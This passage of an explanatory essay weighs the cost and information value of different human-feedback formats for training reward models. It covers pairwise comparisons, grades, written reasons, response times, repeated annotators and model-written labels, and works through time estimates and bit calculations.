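Six comparisons among four answers provide less information than six comparisons of separate pairs, because some of the results follow from the others. If A beats B and B beats C, a consistent annotator will also prefer A to C. A strict ranking of four answers carries at most 4.58 bits.

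Despite the 6-to-1 ratio, models trained on the marked errors made fewer errors of all three kinds than models trained on the preferences, in both human and automatic evaluation. The result is valuable because few studies compare two formats at roughly equal cost per question. However, it comes from a small model and a task in which workers could check each fact against supplied passages. Marking spans would be less useful for the birthday invitation, where the problem may be the tone of the whole text.

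In summarization, by contrast, a reward model trained on comparisons and used to pick the best of 64 summaries beat every method that only fine-tuned the summarizer, including fine-tuning on revisions guided by critiques. It did so at every sample size, although a comparison takes a third as long as a critique. This approach saves annotation time but uses more compute later, because the model has to write 64 summaries for each one it delivers. Combining both kinds of feedback worked best. With 5,000 samples, people preferred the resulting summary to a human-written one 50.8% of the time, compared with 31.3% for critique-guided fine-tuning alone.

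Wu and colleagues paid $1.65 per question for either kind of feedback, or $16.50 an hour, which comes to about 28 cents per preference label. These are 2023 rates for general workers, and prices for expert annotation are harder to find. Lambert calls preference data collection one of the most opaque parts of the pipeline. He says a smaller contract with a data vendor costs about $500,000 and delivery typically takes six weeks, but he gives no price per comparison or per expert hour.

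The choice between formats depends little on the hourly rate if the same people would do both tasks. At $16.50 an hour, a 61.5-second comparison costs 28 cents, and two more minutes to give a reason cost another 55 cents. At an illustrative $100 an hour, those costs are $1.71 and $3.33. In both cases, the reason costs about twice as much as the comparison.

Finer feedback also has drawbacks beyond the time it takes to collect. Lambert warns that data that do not fit easily into an existing training pipeline often go stale and waste resources. Preference data work best when the responses come from the current family of models, so a team that collects reasons before it can train on them may have changed models by the time it can use them.

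### The break-even point for a written reason

The measured time for critiquing one summary is a starting point for estimating how long it takes to explain a choice, although the tasks differ. If a reason takes as long as a critique, a comparison with a reason takes 244 seconds, as long as four plain comparisons. The reason must then add as much information as three more comparisons to justify the extra time.

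That estimate is probably too pessimistic, because an annotator who has just compared two responses has already read them. Subtracting the time for a comparison leaves 121 seconds for the reason, which must then be as useful as about two comparisons to justify collecting it. The lower limit is the typing time alone, which is 23 seconds for an average critique of 20 tokens, or about 15 words, at 40 words a minute. In 100 hours, annotators could produce 5,850 plain comparisons, or between 1,480 and 4,260 with reasons, depending on which estimate is right.

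Whether a reason is worth that much depends on what the developer wants to learn. In the earlier example with eight possible deciding features, a well-designed comparison provides 0.53 bits, and reasons that are right 70% of the time provide 1.28 bits each, so each reason is worth 2.4 such comparisons. The table shows how often reasons would have to be right to break even.

| Time for the reason | Comparisons it must be worth | Accuracy needed |
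|---|---|---|
| 182.5 s, a full critique | 2.97 | 77% |
| 121 s, with the reading already done | 1.97 | 64% |
| 23 s, typing only | 0.37 | 33% |

Nobody has measured how often annotators correctly name the feature that decided their choice, so the accuracy column is a target to compare future measurements against. The swap experiment in *Aligning to Illusions* gives reason to doubt their accuracy when the choice is subtle, but it does not provide a rate.

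The table also overstates how much comparisons usually reveal, because it assumes they are designed to isolate features, and few developers do this. Ordinary comparisons cannot separate two features that always occur together, so in that case any reason that is more accurate than a guess is worth collecting. Reasons are less useful when they are obvious. If a reader can already guess the reason with 95% confidence, only 0.43 bits remain to learn. Even a perfectly accurate reason then provides only as much information as 0.8 comparisons, so it is worth collecting only if it takes less than 50 seconds.

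Reasons can also help a model learn the labels from fewer pairs. Just and colleagues found that, on one dataset, 3,000 pairs with reasons worked as well as 9,000 without. If human reasons had the same effect, they would be worth buying as long as each pair cost no more than three times as much, which is almost exactly the middle estimate in the table. But a language model wrote the reasons in that study at little cost, so a developer who wants only this benefit doesn't need to pay people to write them.

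Asking for reasons is more worthwhile when responses are long, because comparing them already takes a while. An expert might spend ten minutes checking two programs before deciding which is better. Explaining the choice for another two minutes would add 20% to the time, so the reason would need to be only a fifth as useful as a comparison to be worth collecting.

### Asking for more on selected pairs

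A developer can reduce the cost by requesting detail only where it is likely to help. Most research on choosing which comparisons to label has studied two-way labels. In *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal*, Yang, Cui and colleagues (2024) had a language model write eight responses to each of 20,000 prompts, then chose one of the 28 possible pairs per prompt for labeling. Depending on the method, they chose the pair with the smallest gap in the model's own implied reward, the pair with the largest gap, or a random pair. An existing reward model supplied the labels.

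Training on the pairs with the smallest gaps gave the best results, and training on those with the largest gaps did worse than training on randomly chosen pairs. The model had predicted the winner correctly in only 55% of the small-gap pairs, so it had more to learn from them. In a related test that ranked pairs across the whole dataset, adding the 5,000 pairs with the largest gaps to the training data lowered performance.

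Fisher information suggests one reason for this pattern. A two-way label gives more than twice as much information at a gap of 0 as at a gap of 2. A four-level label gives nearly the same amount at both (0.295 and 0.273), so choosing near ties would matter much less with four-level labels. The grade adds 0.045 at a gap of 0 and 0.168 at a gap of 2. A developer who used the small-gap rule to choose which pairs to grade would therefore tend to grade the pairs where grading helps least. This reasoning applies imperfectly, because a small predicted gap may only mean that the model has not yet learned what people think.

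Grading every pair adds only 6% to 10% to annotation time, so choosing which pairs to grade matters little. It matters more for reasons, which take much longer to collect. One approach is to record the choice first and ask for an explanation only if the choice contradicts a confident prediction by the current reward model. Suppose this happens for 20% of pairs and each explanation takes 121 seconds. The average pair then takes 86 seconds, compared with 182.5 if every choice is explained, and 100 hours of annotation yield 4,200 pairs, 840 of them with reasons.

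This rule would flag an annotator's choice to reject the livelier invitation because its opening line insults a guest. It would miss choices that the reward model predicts correctly for the wrong reason, such as a preference for the drug warning that the model predicts from length. Also asking for reasons on a small random sample would show how common such cases are.

### Response time

People usually decide faster when they have a strong preference, so the time they take could show preference strength without an extra question. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time*, use a model from psychology in which evidence builds up randomly until it reaches one of two barriers, at $a$ or $-a$. The average speed at which it drifts is the difference in value $u$. If $c$ is 1 for one option and −1 for the other, and $t$ is the decision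 time, then

$$P(c=1)=\sigma(2au),\qquad \mathbb{E}[t]=\frac{a}{u}\tanh(au),\qquad \frac{\mathbb{E}[c]}{\mathbb{E}[t]}=\frac{u}{a}$$

The choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, and the average choice divided by the average response time gives the difference in value, up to a constant. This ratio is still informative when everyone chooses the same option, because response time varies with the strength of the preference.

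With barriers at $\pm\frac12$, $u$ equals the reward gap. The Fisher information in a choice and its decision time together then equals the expected decision time, which is 0.250 at a gap of 0, 0.190 at a gap of 2 and 0.121 at a gap of 4. A timed choice therefore carries no more information than an untimed one at a gap of 0, but as much as 1.8 untimed choices at a gap of 2 and 6.8 at a gap of 4. Li and colleagues reach the same qualitative conclusion. In simulations fitted to three datasets of human choices and response times, their method identified the best option more reliably when it used times as well as choices.

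Later work extends the theory:

- Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, show that with linear rewards, the error from choices alone grows exponentially with the size of the rewards, while adding response times makes the growth polynomial. They tested the approach on preferences between images.
- *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (2025) fits the same ratio of average choice to average time with a general family of functions.
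- *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) proves that a reward model can use response times to adapt to kinds of annotators it has not seen, which two-way labels alone do not always allow.

The evidence so far suggests that response time does not help with real preferences between chatbot responses. When Kaufmann and colleagues simulated response times, their method matched ordinary training with 61% to 83% of the data. But on the real preferences in MultiPref, response time was not a useful signal and did worse than stated strength. They suspect this is because the annotation form also asked for strength, categories and a justification, so the recorded time covered much more than the decision.

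Reading time is probably another obstacle. Li and colleagues assume that the time a person needs to take in the options is constant, which may be reasonable for pictures of products. But with two long answers about a drug interaction, reading can take a minute and the decision a few seconds, so a slow response may only mean that the text was long. Li and colleagues also warn that crowdworkers' attention varies. Recording response times takes almost no effort, so a developer can test whether they predict anything before relying on them. However, the best form for measuring them has two buttons and no other questions, which makes response times hard to combine with grades or reasons.

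### Several annotators per pair

Agreement between annotators was the best signal of preference strength that Kaufmann and colleagues tested. Four people labeled each MultiPref pair. Ranking the pairs by how much they agreed raised the RewardBench 2 score by 3.0 points over ordinary training. It also matched the final score of ordinary training with about 30% fewer pairs.

That saving does not cover the cost of the extra annotators. Four labels on each of 70 pairs make 280 labels, compared with 100 if one label per pair were enough. The method is good value for a developer who already has several labels per pair and has been reducing them to a majority vote. A developer starting from nothing has to consider whether the money would be better spent on labeling new pairs.

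Labeling new pairs usually provides more information about which responses are better than labeling the same pair repeatedly. If annotators pick the better response 75% of the time, three labels on three different pairs provide 0.57 bits of this information, while three labels on one pair provide 0.45. Repeated labels make up for this by showing which pairs people find clear and which they disagree on, which can't be seen from a single label. But agreement on a pair doesn't measure how important the difference between the responses is.

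### Labels and reasons written by models

Many teams avoid these costs by having a language model do the annotation. Lambert writes that new projects often use AI feedback or existing reward models instead of any human data. He adds that the balance between human and AI preferences in the latest models is unknown.

A model can supply grades and reasons as readily as two-way labels, so the trade-off between detail and quantity almost disappears. The main problem is then systematic error. Suppose a model's labels imply a reward gap that differs from the human one by 0.5. Collecting more of them makes the estimate more stable but leaves it wrong by 0.5. At a true gap of 2, about 38 human two-way labels or 15 graded ones would give an estimate with a typical error of 0.5, and more human labels would reduce that error. Model labels are therefore most useful where a developer would otherwise have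 very few human ones. The developer still needs a small human sample to measure the systematic error.

Models can also do part of the work of explaining. In the experiments with summaries, people preferred GPT-3's revision of its own summary to the original 59.4% of the time when the model had no critique, and 63.9% of the time when it had a human one. The critique took three minutes of an annotator's time and added 4.5 percentage points, and newer models may need the help even less on a task like this. Critiques had a clearer effect on content. Revisions addressed the annotator's main point 49.6% of the time with a critique and 30.8% without.

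Annotators could give reasons faster if a model listed the differences between two responses and they selected the one that mattered. If selecting takes 10 seconds, the reason needs to be only a sixth as useful as a comparison to justify the time. Annotators might accept a plausible suggestion that had nothing to do with their choice, just as participants in the swap experiment accepted a response they had rejected. The list could include a difference that does not exist, to show how often this happens. It could also include an empty field for reasons that are not listed.
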